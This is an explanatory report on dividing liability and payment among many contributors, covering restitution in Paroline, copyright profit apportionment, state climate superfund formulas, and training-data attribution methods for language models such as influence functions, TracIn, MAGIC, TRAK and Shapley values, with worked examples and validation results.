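The defendant in *Paroline* was one of thousands who had images of the same child's abuse, and the court had no land to measure and no reliable record of exposure to use in dividing the loss. The victim claimed nearly $3.4 million, including almost $3 million for lost income and about $500,000 for future treatment and counselling.

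The trial judge awarded nothing because the government could not prove which losses Paroline had caused. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held him responsible for the entire loss.

The US Supreme Court rejected both results by five votes to four. Awarding nothing would defeat a statute that makes restitution mandatory, and might suggest to offenders that possessing such images harms nobody. Awarding the full amount would make one person pay for the acts of thousands of others, with no practical way to recover money from them. The majority added that such an order might violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

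It told trial judges to order an amount that fits the defendant's "relative role in the causal process", which should be neither severe nor nominal. A judge should start with the victim's total loss from the trade in her images. The majority then suggested several factors for setting the defendant's part:

- how many offenders courts have already convicted of contributing to the loss, and how many more they are likely to convict
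- how many offenders there are in total, as far as anyone can reliably estimate
- whether the defendant copied or distributed the images, or had any connection with their production
- how many images of the victim the defendant had

The majority declined to turn these factors into a formula, although the choice of denominator can greatly change the result. A filing for the victim put Paroline's share at 1/71,000 of the loss, or $47. Suppose courts eventually convict 1,000 of those 71,000 people. If each paid $47, she would receive $47,000 of her $3.4 million loss. Dividing the whole loss among the 1,000 would compensate her fully at $3,400 each, but each offender would then also pay the shares of 70 people who were never convicted.

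Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Scalia and Thomas, thought only the total number of offenders could logically measure Paroline's relative role, which would produce the trivial awards the majority wanted to avoid. More fundamentally, he argued that the statute required proof of the loss caused by this defendant, and that any figure a judge chose would be arbitrary. Trial judges who awarded this victim less than her full loss had already ordered amounts from $50 to $530,000, and most defendants had to pay $5,000 or less. Roberts would have awarded nothing and left Congress to rewrite the law.

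Justice Sotomayor, in a separate dissent, would have ordered Paroline to pay the full amount. She read the statute to require this, and joint and several liability was the usual rule for an intentional wrong that courts cannot divide. She would have let defendants pay in instalments to protect them from ruin. A wealthy offender might pay $56,000 a year, roughly the victim's annual loss over the next 60 years, and other offenders' payments would reduce the balance.

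The Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018 kept the relative-role standard but set a minimum award of $3,000 for each offender convicted of trafficking in child pornography, a category that includes possession. A victim's total recovery still cannot exceed her loss. The Act also lets victims claim a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a reserve that offenders help finance.

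The $3,000 minimum avoids a calculation that nobody can make, but it does not estimate what any offender did. If every offender paid only that amount, the victim in *Paroline* would need payments from 1,134 of them to recover $3.4 million.

### Division of an infringer's profits

Authors who want payment from AI developers are often asking for a share of a gain rather than compensation for an injury. Copyright law already has a rule for dividing gains in 17 U.S.C. section 504(b), which lets the owner of an infringed work recover actual losses and any profits attributable to the infringement that are not already counted in those losses. To establish those profits, the owner need only prove the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must prove its deductible expenses and how much of the profit came from something other than the copyrighted work.

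Congress took this approach partly from the case law, including *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940). MGM had used parts of the play *Dishonored Lady* in its film *Letty Lynton* without permission. The film made a net profit of about $587,000, and the trial court awarded all of it to the playwrights. The appeals court reduced the award to 20%, or about $117,500, because most of the profit came from MGM's stars, production and other work. The judges admitted they could not calculate an exact share and chose a figure they thought would favour the playwrights. The Supreme Court upheld the reduced award.

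The owner must still connect the revenue to the infringement. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the clothing retailer had run an advertisement showing a model wearing a designer's eyewear without the designer's permission. The appeals court held that the designer could not simply present the company's total revenue and require it to explain which sales were unrelated to the advertisement.

If a court found that a developer's use of training data infringed copyright, section 504(b) would make the developer, which holds the evidence, bear much of the uncertainty about the data's influence. Authors get nothing under this rule if the use was lawful.

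Apportionment is awkward when many owners claim the same profit. If each author received the 20% awarded to the playwrights in *Sheldon*, five authors would exhaust the profit, so courts would have to set the shares together or cap their total.

### Division by emissions

Vermont and New York tried to avoid arguments about each company's effect by writing a formula into law. Vermont's 2024 statute covers emissions from 1995 to 2024, according to the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *An act relating to climate change cost recovery*. Under the formula published by the Vermont Legislature, a company's bill is

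the state's cost × the company's covered emissions ÷ the covered emissions of all liable companies.

The state treasurer calculates the cost. Liability does not depend on fault. It is proportionate, except that members of a corporate group are jointly and severally liable for the group's bill.

New York's legislature set the total in its climate Superfund law at $75 billion over 25 years. *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026) reports that the law applies to companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions worldwide from 2000 to 2024. If the liable companies had together produced 100 billion tons, one that produced 5 billion would owe 5%, or $3.75 billion. Because the calculation excludes smaller producers, a company's share of the total can be larger than its share of world emissions.

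The formula is more accurate than most of the others because one tonne of emissions is much like another. Deciding whom to assign each tonne to is harder. The New York law counts emissions associated with extracting fossil fuels and refining crude oil, and charges the producers, although drivers, airlines and power stations burned much of the fuel. A payment scheme for training data would require a similar choice between the people who wrote the documents and the companies that collected them.

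So far, the courts have objected to the states' authority to impose such charges, not to how the charges are calculated. On 31 August 2026, a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, struck down New York's law. According to *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026), she concluded that the law would in effect regulate greenhouse gas emissions, which the federal Clean Air Act prevents a state from doing beyond its borders. She also found that it intruded on foreign affairs. A second federal judge ruled against the law on 23 September, according to *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* (Jones, 2026), and New York has appealed both decisions.

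In Vermont, Judge Mary Kay Lanthier heard arguments in March and reserved her decision (Insurance Journal, 2026). According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026), the federal government's suit against the Vermont law was still pending in September. The New York and Vermont laws may also depend on *Suncor v. Boulder County*, which the US Supreme Court was due to hear in October. Winters (2026), in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, notes that a decision may not come until spring 2027 and could invalidate every state's attempt to recover climate costs from fossil fuel companies.

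### Substitutes for measured effect

Each of these rules uses a quantity that is easier to determine, instead of requiring anyone to measure what would have happened without a particular contributor. A rule is only as good as the connection between that quantity and the contributor's actual effect.

| Rule | What sets the share | When the share matches the effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Sindell* and *Hymowitz* | Sales | Every pill carried the same risk |
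| *Barker* | Length and intensity of exposure | Risk rose in proportion to exposure |
| *Burlington Northern* | Land area, years and type of chemical | Spills were even across land and time |
| *Paroline* | A judge's estimate, at least $3,000 since 2018 | Nobody can check |
| *Sheldon* | A judge's estimate | Nobody can check |
| Vermont and New York | Tonnes of emissions | Each tonne did equal damage |

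For training data, the obvious substitute for market share is the number of words each contributor supplied. Words are easy to count but, unlike DES pills, they are not interchangeable. Suppose one archive contains a million words of news that hundreds of other sites also carry, and a specialist's manual contains 10,000 words on a rare disease that no other source describes. Dividing the money by word count would give the archive about 99% of it, even for answers about the disease.

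Word counts are also easy to manipulate. Publishers who expect to be paid by the word can use a language model to produce more words at almost no cost. The drug companies, by contrast, could not change their past sales after a court had based liability on those sales. A rule that works for past events may therefore fail for ongoing payments.

An attribution score could improve on word counts without being exact. The calculation in *Burlington Northern* included a 50% allowance for error, and the Supreme Court accepted it. But the trial judge could also compare the result with evidence from the site. For an attribution score, the equivalent evidence would come from retraining the model without the contribution.

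## How do attribution methods estimate the effect of one training example?

Directly measuring one document's leave-one-out effect requires retraining the whole model without that document. Doing this for each of a million documents would take a million runs, and several times as many to average out retraining noise, the differences between runs on identical data. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) checked attribution methods against real retraining by training on each of 100 subsets of the data up to 100 times.

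Retraining a language model without one example is practical only on a small scale. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model with 7 billion weights, but removed passages from a short run of extra training, not from the original data. The researchers repeated this run, which used 512 passages of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time.

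Attribution methods try to predict the effect of removing a training example with far less training than it would take to retrain the model without it. Some start from the finished weights, others from records of the training run or from a collection of smaller experiments. The methods that need the least computation compare texts without using the model.

### The influence function

An influence function uses a trained model's weights to estimate the effect of removing a training example, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s for small models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

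Suppose there are *n* training examples. Let θ stand for the model's weights and *L*(*z*, θ) for the loss on an example *z*. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that give the lowest average loss:

*R*(θ) = (1/*n*) × [*L*(*z*₁, θ) + … + *L*(*z*ₙ, θ)]

To change how much one example *z* counts, the method adds ε*L*(*z*, θ) to this average, where ε is a small number. Setting ε to −1/*n* removes the example by cancelling its term. The method calculates how fast the weights change with ε when ε is close to zero, and assumes that this rate holds all the way to −1/*n*.

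The derivation uses two more symbols. The gradient, ∇, is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of the curvatures of *R*, showing how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero, and the rest follows from that:

1. Before the change, ∇*R*(θ̂) = 0.
2. After the change, the weights are θ̂ + Δ, and ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
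3. If Δ is small, ∇*R*(θ̂ + Δ) is roughly *H*Δ, and ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂ + Δ) is roughly ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).
4. Therefore *H*Δ + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂), where multiplying by *H*⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by the curvature.
5. Setting ε to −1/*n* gives the change from removing the example: Δ ≈ (1/*n*) *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ̂).

To get from the weights to some behaviour *b*, such as the loss on a disputed answer, multiply by the gradient of *b*:

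change in *b* ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*b*(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The raised T means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The formula gives the change from removing the example, so the leave-one-out effect is the same number with the opposite sign.

An example gets a large score if it affects weights that matter to the answer and few other examples affect those weights. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training data to removing the example. The specialist's manual described earlier can therefore have more influence per word than the widely copied news.

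### Removing 9 from 2, 4 and 9

The formula is easy to check on a model with one weight, θ, that learns only the mean of its data. The model's loss on a number *x* is ½(*x* − θ)². With the data 2, 4 and 9, the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 5.

At θ = 5, the gradient of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing 9 will change the mean by (1/3) × (−4) = −1.33. The mean of the remaining values, 2 and 4, is 3, so the actual change is −2.

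The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature with 9 still in the data. Each number contributes a third of the curvature, so two-thirds remains after the removal. Dividing −1.33 by 2/3 gives the true change, −2. In general, the true change in this model is (θ̂ − *x*)/(*n* − 1) and the estimate is (θ̂ − *x*)/*n*. The estimate is 67% of the true change with three numbers, 99% with 100 and 99.9999% with a million.

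More data does not help in the same way when the contribution is a fixed share of the data. The formula estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the estimates for its members. In the mean model, the estimate for removing *k* of *n* numbers is (*n* − *k*)/*n* of the true change. If a publisher's archive makes up 10% of the data, the estimate is 10% too low whether the data contain a thousand items or a billion. Koh and Liang left open how to handle changes this large.

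### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the average loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, and that training reached that point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so the Hessian may have no inverse.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the resulting mismatch to three differences between the formula and retraining:

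- Retraining starts from random weights and may end at a different low point, while the formula describes a small move from the current weights.
- To make the Hessian invertible, programmers add a positive number to the curvature. This "damping" has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current weights.
- If training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer, whichever example is missing.

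Errors from the straight-line approximation (the problem in the mean example) and from approximating *H*⁻¹ were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks they tested. They concluded that the usual estimates are fairly good answers to a different question, namely what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to fit one example less well while keeping its other outputs and its weights as close as possible to what they were. This result is called the proximal Bregman response function, and the damped formula approximates it well.

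*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents this as a remedy for the original formula's poor performance. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to language models, replacing *H* with a non-negative version of the curvature plus damping. But a court applying the but-for test would want to know about a model never trained on the document, which may differ from an adjusted version of the finished model.

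The Hessian can also be too large to store. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing *H*⁻¹∇*b* step by step, once for each answer, and then multiplying the result by each training example's gradient. EK-FAC, a common method for language models, instead approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of much smaller matrices.

Attribution is also harder for facts that a language model knows well. The usual loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gradient of this loss contains the factor 1 − *p*, so if the model is 99% sure of the next token, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without that factor. The words that state a fact may then contribute almost nothing to the document's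 score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further. Yu and colleagues use a loss whose gradient lacks this factor, −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and keep only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Their change should matter most for facts that many documents repeat, since a model is likely to predict those confidently.

### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which avoids the Hessian by using a record of training. The method starts from the idea of crediting each example with the fall in loss on the answer whenever training uses that example. If training uses one example at a time, the credits add up to the total fall in loss.

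Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and trains on two copies of the number 4. The loss is half the squared error, as before, and each step moves the weight halfway to 4. The first copy moves the weight to 2 and cuts the loss from 8 to 2. The second copy moves it to 3 and cuts the loss to 0.5. The first copy gets a credit of 6 and the second gets 1.5, although they are identical. With only one copy, training would take a single step and end at a loss of 2, so removing either copy raises the final loss by 1.5.

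The practical version of TracIn does not have this problem. It uses checkpoints, copies of the weights that the developer saved at intervals, and gives example *z* this score for answer *q*:

score = the sum over checkpoints of η × ∇*L*(*z*)·∇*L*(*q*)

Here η is the step size, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the products. Identical copies of an example get equal scores because the formula evaluates them at the same saved weights. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement, since another run would have used the data in a different order. The formula also works for batches, where there is no obvious way to divide the idealised credits among the examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that training on one example at a time would be far too slow in practice.

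TracIn still leaves out what later training does to an earlier change. In the example, the first copy moved the weight by 2, but without that move the second step would have been larger, so removing the first copy lowers the final weight by only 1. Unrolling accounts for this by following the change through every later step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the formula for a run of *T* steps that used *z* at step *t*:

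change in loss ≈ η × ∇*L*(*q*, θ_T)ᵀ (*I* − η*H*_{T−1}) … (*I* − η*H*_{t+1}) ∇*L*(*z*, θ_t)

*I* is the matrix equivalent of 1, and each bracket describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the change. In the example, the step size is ½ and the curvature is 1, so each later step halves the change.

| Effect on the final loss | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, idealised credit | 6 | 1.5 |
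| Unrolled estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Training without that copy | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The unrolled estimate treats the copies equally but is too low, again because it follows a straight line where the loss curves.

Full unrolling requires the weights at every training step, which is too much to store for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues reduce the storage needed with SOURCE, a method that divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each. Six checkpoints were enough in their experiments. SOURCE can also handle a model trained in several stages on different data, as most chatbots are, whereas an ordinary influence function assumes that the final weights are the best ones for all the data together.

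Many attribution formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which bases each step partly on earlier gradients and rescales it separately for each weight. Removing an example therefore also changes how AdamW uses later gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that accounts for these effects, but its errors build up over the steps after an example is used, so its estimates tend to be worse for examples used early in training.

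*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the unrolled derivative exactly. It gives every training example an importance weight, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and works backwards from the answer through the whole of training. It saves some of the model's earlier states and recomputes the rest. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes the underlying technique and its use on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

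Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the starting weights and data order, so MAGIC estimates how one particular model would have turned out with different training data. Most earlier methods estimate an average over possible training runs.

Attributing one answer to training examples takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That might be acceptable for one lawsuit over a small model, but a payment scheme would have to cover millions of answers. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by running it on blends of many answers and estimating the scores for each answer from a few blends. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

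Another limitation of MAGIC is that it works only if the results vary smoothly with the importance weights, and many standard training programs do not meet this condition. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but this leaves out the effect of any data used in those steps.

### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels, which date from 2022, replace calculations about one training run with statistics about many. Researchers train models on random subsets of the data and record how each behaves on the same question. They then fit an equation that predicts the behaviour from which examples were present:

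*b* ≈ β₀ + β₁*w*₁ + … + βₙ*w*ₙ

Each *w* is 1 if the subset contained the corresponding example and 0 if it did not, and each β is that example's estimated effect. Once the training runs are finished, researchers can predict the result of removing any set of examples by addition.

The estimated effects depend on the size of the subsets. In the earlier example, any ten of the 100 documents containing a fact are enough for the model to state it, so one document makes a difference only in subsets that contain exactly nine of the other 99. If every document has a 10% chance of being in a subset, this happens about 13% of the time, so each document's β is about 0.13. If the chance is 50%, nearly every subset contains far more than ten of the documents, and each β is practically zero. Researchers who trained only on large subsets would conclude that none of the 100 documents mattered.

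TRAK (2023) is designed to make similar predictions with far fewer models. For each of a handful of trained models, it computes every example's gradient, compresses it into a short list of numbers by random projection, and applies a formula much like the influence function. It then averages the results across models. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, *k* models, *N* training examples and *n* answers require *k* × (*N* + *n*) gradients. With ten models, a million documents and 1,000 answers, that is about 10 million gradients. TRAK stores the compressed gradients, so extra answers require little additional computation.

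### The Shapley value

The Shapley value also uses subsets, but it is designed to divide a total. If *N* is the set of all *n* examples and *v*(*S*) is the behaviour of a model trained only on the subset *S*, example *i* receives

φᵢ = the sum over all subsets *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

|*S*| is the number of examples in *S*, and an exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one. The first bracket is the chance that, in a random order, the members of *S* come before *i* and everyone else comes after. The second is what *i* adds at that point.

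For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, let *v* be the mean of a subset, with the empty set counted as 0. In a random order, 9 has a 1/3 chance of coming first, which raises the mean from 0 to 9. It has a 1/6 chance of coming second after 2, adding 3.5, and a 1/6 chance of coming second after 4, adding 2.5. It has a 1/3 chance of coming last, adding 2. Its Shapley value is 3 + 0.58 + 0.42 + 0.67 = 4.67. The table gives the values for all three numbers, where a positive value means the number raises the mean on average.

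| Number | Influence estimate | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −0.58 |
| 4 | −0.33 | −0.50 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 4.67 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the mean, which makes them attractive for setting payments. But 2 has a negative share, so a payment scheme based on these figures would have to charge whoever supplied it or round the payment up to zero. The shares also depend on the value given to the empty set. If that value were 3 instead of 0, every share would fall by 1 and the share for 4 would become slightly negative.

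Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a model for every subset of the *n* training examples, or 2ⁿ models. Three examples require eight models, but 100 documents require about 10³⁰. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which examples could be added, though each order still involves up to *n* training runs. They can also group the data, for example by publisher. Ten publishers have 1,024 possible combinations, which is feasible for a small model. In-Run Data Shapley, one of the recent methods that Liu and colleagues list, avoids retraining by assigning credit within a single training run. Its shares therefore apply to that run, while the original Shapley value compares models trained from scratch on different subsets.

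### Comparing texts

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores a document by the words it shares with the answer, without using the model. Rare words count for more, and the formula limits the advantage of long documents and repeated words. Embedding methods compare texts more loosely, by meaning. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and a document scores high if its list is similar to the answer's.

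OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the model's training data. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds because the institute indexed them in advance. It works for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public.

All these methods assume that a similar text is likely to have been influential. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 attribution methods on five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, agreed moderately well on how to rank the training data. Agreement was low between methods that used different kinds, and it varied with the task. A text search that takes little compute is therefore a poor substitute for a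 gradient method when someone needs the full ranking.

In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small network to reproduce gradient-based scores from the text alone. It scored examples about 35 times faster than a gradient method applied to the original model, which had 4 billion weights. Its performance dropped sharply on kinds of text it had not seen in training, so its scores for an unusual contributor might be unreliable.

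### What can run on a large language model

Gradient methods now run on large models. Liu and colleagues applied EK-FAC and two simpler gradient methods to a model with 110 billion weights, using four Nvidia H200 chips. They saved memory partly by storing each layer's gradient as two smaller tables whose product is the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one passage's full gradient contains about 16.8 million numbers, one for each weight. For a passage of 512 tokens, the two tables contain only 4.2 million numbers in total.

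Each test, however, covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would be about 38 million times as large. For a full training set, developers can compress the gradients, score only a sample, or use a text search to choose candidates for a gradient method. The search may miss influential documents that do not resemble the answer.

Limited access is often as much of an obstacle as limited computing power, because outsiders can run most of these methods only on models whose developers publish both the weights and the training data.

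| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | The full training program | At least one training run per contribution |
| Influence function | Final weights | One gradient per example, plus the curvature |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | One gradient per example at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints and the training settings | Gradients and curvature at each checkpoint |
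| MAGIC | The full training program, starting weights and data order | Three to five training runs per answer |
| Datamodels | The full training program | Many training runs on subsets |
| TRAK | The weights of several trained models | One gradient per example for each model |
| Shapley value, exact | The full training program | 2ⁿ training runs for *n* contributions |
| BM25, OLMoTrace | The answer | Building an index, then a quick search |

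### Estimators and legal tests

Several of these methods resemble legal tests of causation, but most of them produce a number, while the legal tests require a yes or no answer. Suppose removing a document lowers the probability that a model makes a false statement from 62% to 60%. The document had an effect, but the model would probably still have made the statement without it. To apply the but-for test, a court would have to decide whether the harm was the statement itself or the higher chance of it.

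Subset experiments can show more directly that a document passes the NESS test. If a model trained on one set of documents states the fact, and a model trained on the same set minus one document does not, that document was necessary to a sufficient set. Retraining noise could also produce this difference, so researchers would have to repeat both runs. A datamodel's β is weaker evidence because it averages over many subsets and does not identify a particular sufficient set.

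TracIn most resembles the English rule on material contribution from *Bonnington*, because it credits an example for helping to reduce the loss even if other examples would have reduced it just as much without that example.

Similarity is relevant to a different legal question, whether the defendant copied a work. In copyright cases, courts often infer copying when the defendant had access to a work and produced something very similar. A close match between a model's answer and a training document is therefore evidence of copying.

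| Estimator | Closest legal counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, and estimates of it such as influence functions and MAGIC | But-for test | If many documents carry the same content, each can score near zero although together they were decisive |
| TracIn | Material contribution | Later training may undo the change that earned the credit |
| Datamodels and other subset methods | NESS test | Subsets that are too large hide the effect of repeated content |
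| Shapley value | Proportional shares | Shares can be negative, and they depend on the starting point and on how the data are grouped |
| BM25, embeddings and exact matching | Evidence of copying | The model may have learned the same words from another source |

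## How closely do the estimates match what retraining shows?

Researchers still have to retrain some models to check whether attribution methods work. They choose some training data, predict what removing it would do, retrain without it and compare the result with the prediction. A method can do well on one version of this test and badly on another.

### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test produces the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the outputs a method predicts for models trained on random subsets of the data and the outputs those models give. Ilyas and Engstrom calculate it in four steps:

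1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a chosen question.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples left out.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted loss and by actual loss, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The score is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an example with four subsets:

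| Subset | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2.4 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

For *n* subsets, the score is 1 − 6 × (the sum of the squared rank differences) / (*n*³ − *n*). In this case that is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Real tests average the score over many questions and use far more subsets. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, estimates that a test needs hundreds of training runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) used 12,000 trained copies of one small image classifier, 40 for each of 300 subsets.

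Only the order of the predictions affects the score. If the predicted losses in the example had been 2.11, 2.12, 2.13 and 2.14, the score would still be 0.8, although the predicted differences would be far too small. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, before plotting them beside the real losses. An error that shrinks every document's attribution score by the same factor does not change how a fixed sum of money is divided in proportion to those scores, but it matters a great deal if a court wants to know whether a document raised the probability of a false statement by 2 percentage points or by 20.

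The test also assumes that the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that two models can have identical scores for each example and still respond quite differently to combinations of data, and this test cannot tell such models apart. It would also miss the joint effect of the 100 documents in the earlier example, because almost every random half of the data contains at least ten of them, the number the model needs to state the fact.

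A high score can also hide large errors about individual documents. Suppose a training set has 1,000 documents, ten of which change the loss by 100 units each and the rest by less than 1 each. If tested on random halves of the data, a method that is right about those ten and guesses the other 990 would score about 0.96, because the ten almost entirely determine how the subsets rank. The owners of the other 990 documents would learn nothing from the method's estimates for their documents.

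### MAGIC's results

MAGIC, which works backwards through the whole of training, has much higher scores on this test than older methods.

| Model | Training covered by the test | Score, 1% of data removed | Score, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | From scratch on 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | |
| ResNet-9 (Chen and colleagues) | The same photographs, average of ten runs | 0.91 | 0.78 |
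| Gemma-2B, a language model (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Fine-tuning on around 300,000 instructions and answers | 0.97 | |
| A language model with 92 million weights (Chen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning on 2,048 passages of children's stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, leaving the original weights alone and training a small number of added ones. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model with about 125 million weights, and again got scores near 1 when they removed little data.

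The scores fall as a larger share of the training data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom report a clear decline at 20%. MAGIC uses a linear approximation around the full training set, which becomes less accurate as more data is removed. It should therefore predict the effect of removing one author's books better than the effect of removing an archive that makes up a fifth of the data.

Accuracy also falls when researchers use less computation. Chen and colleagues attributed 500 answers with 100 backward passes through training, instead of the 500 that MAGIC needs. With 1% of the data removed, the best score fell from 0.91 to 0.45 on the image classifier and from 0.995 to 0.55 on the language model.

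TRAK and EK-FAC did much worse than MAGIC in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. Their predictions correlated only weakly with the real losses on the image classifier (about 0.25) and were no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because TRAK and EK-FAC predict an average over many training runs, while MAGIC follows a single run. When Vary and colleagues compared EK-FAC's predictions with averages over five runs per subset, EK-FAC scored 0.464 on GPT-2, which is far better than guessing but still far below MAGIC's results.

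### Retraining noise

Retraining noise can change a model's answer as much as the choice of training data does. Ilyas and Engstrom call the resulting error irreducible, because no method can use the training data to predict a difference that the data did not cause.

Vary and colleagues show how this noise lowers the linear datamodeling score. Let λ be the variance between runs on the same data, divided by the variance that comes from changing the data. If researchers average *R* runs for each subset, then

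measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/*R*)

The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlation, but in their tests the rank correlation differed from that by only about 0.02. Putting a true score of 1 into it gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect:

| Model and training | λ | Highest score, one run per subset | Highest score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
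| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.7 on the image classifier could therefore come from a nearly perfect method and a noisy test. Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by estimating λ from as few as two runs per subset. The two language models probably have less noise partly because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Large-scale pretraining, the long initial stage on general text, starts from random weights, as the image classifier's training does.

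Noise is a much greater problem for a single example. Each subset in the image test left out half of the 50,000 photographs, so the differences between subsets combined thousands of small effects. If those effects add up, the variance between subsets is about 12,500 times the variance of the individual effects (50,000 × ½ × ½). The noise variance is 3.43 times that. Taking the square root, the typical random difference between runs is about 207 times the typical effect of one photograph.

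Averaging over more runs reduces the noise only slowly. To reduce the uncertainty to half the typical effect, researchers would need about 343,000 runs with the photograph and as many without it. The same calculation for GPT-2, which Vary and colleagues fine-tuned on subsets of 4,656 passages, gives about 3,600 runs of each kind. An unusually influential example would require fewer runs.

Experiments on single examples support this. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) measured leave-one-out effects repeatedly with different starting weights, data orders and batch sizes. The average correlation between repetitions never exceeded about 0.15, so an example that seemed important in one run usually did not in another. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn also vary considerably between runs.

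*RL-IF* (2026), which covers models that learn by trial and error, deals with the problem by testing groups of samples. It removed 4,096 samples at a time and retrained 32 times for each of 100 groups. This gives a more stable measurement, but of the effect of a group rather than of a single sample.

MAGIC avoids the noise by following a single training run. This makes the effect of one document measurable in principle, though the measurement may apply only to that run. It is better suited to settling a dispute about one chatbot's answer than to setting regular payments, because an author's income from those payments would depend partly on the order in which a developer happened to shuffle the data.

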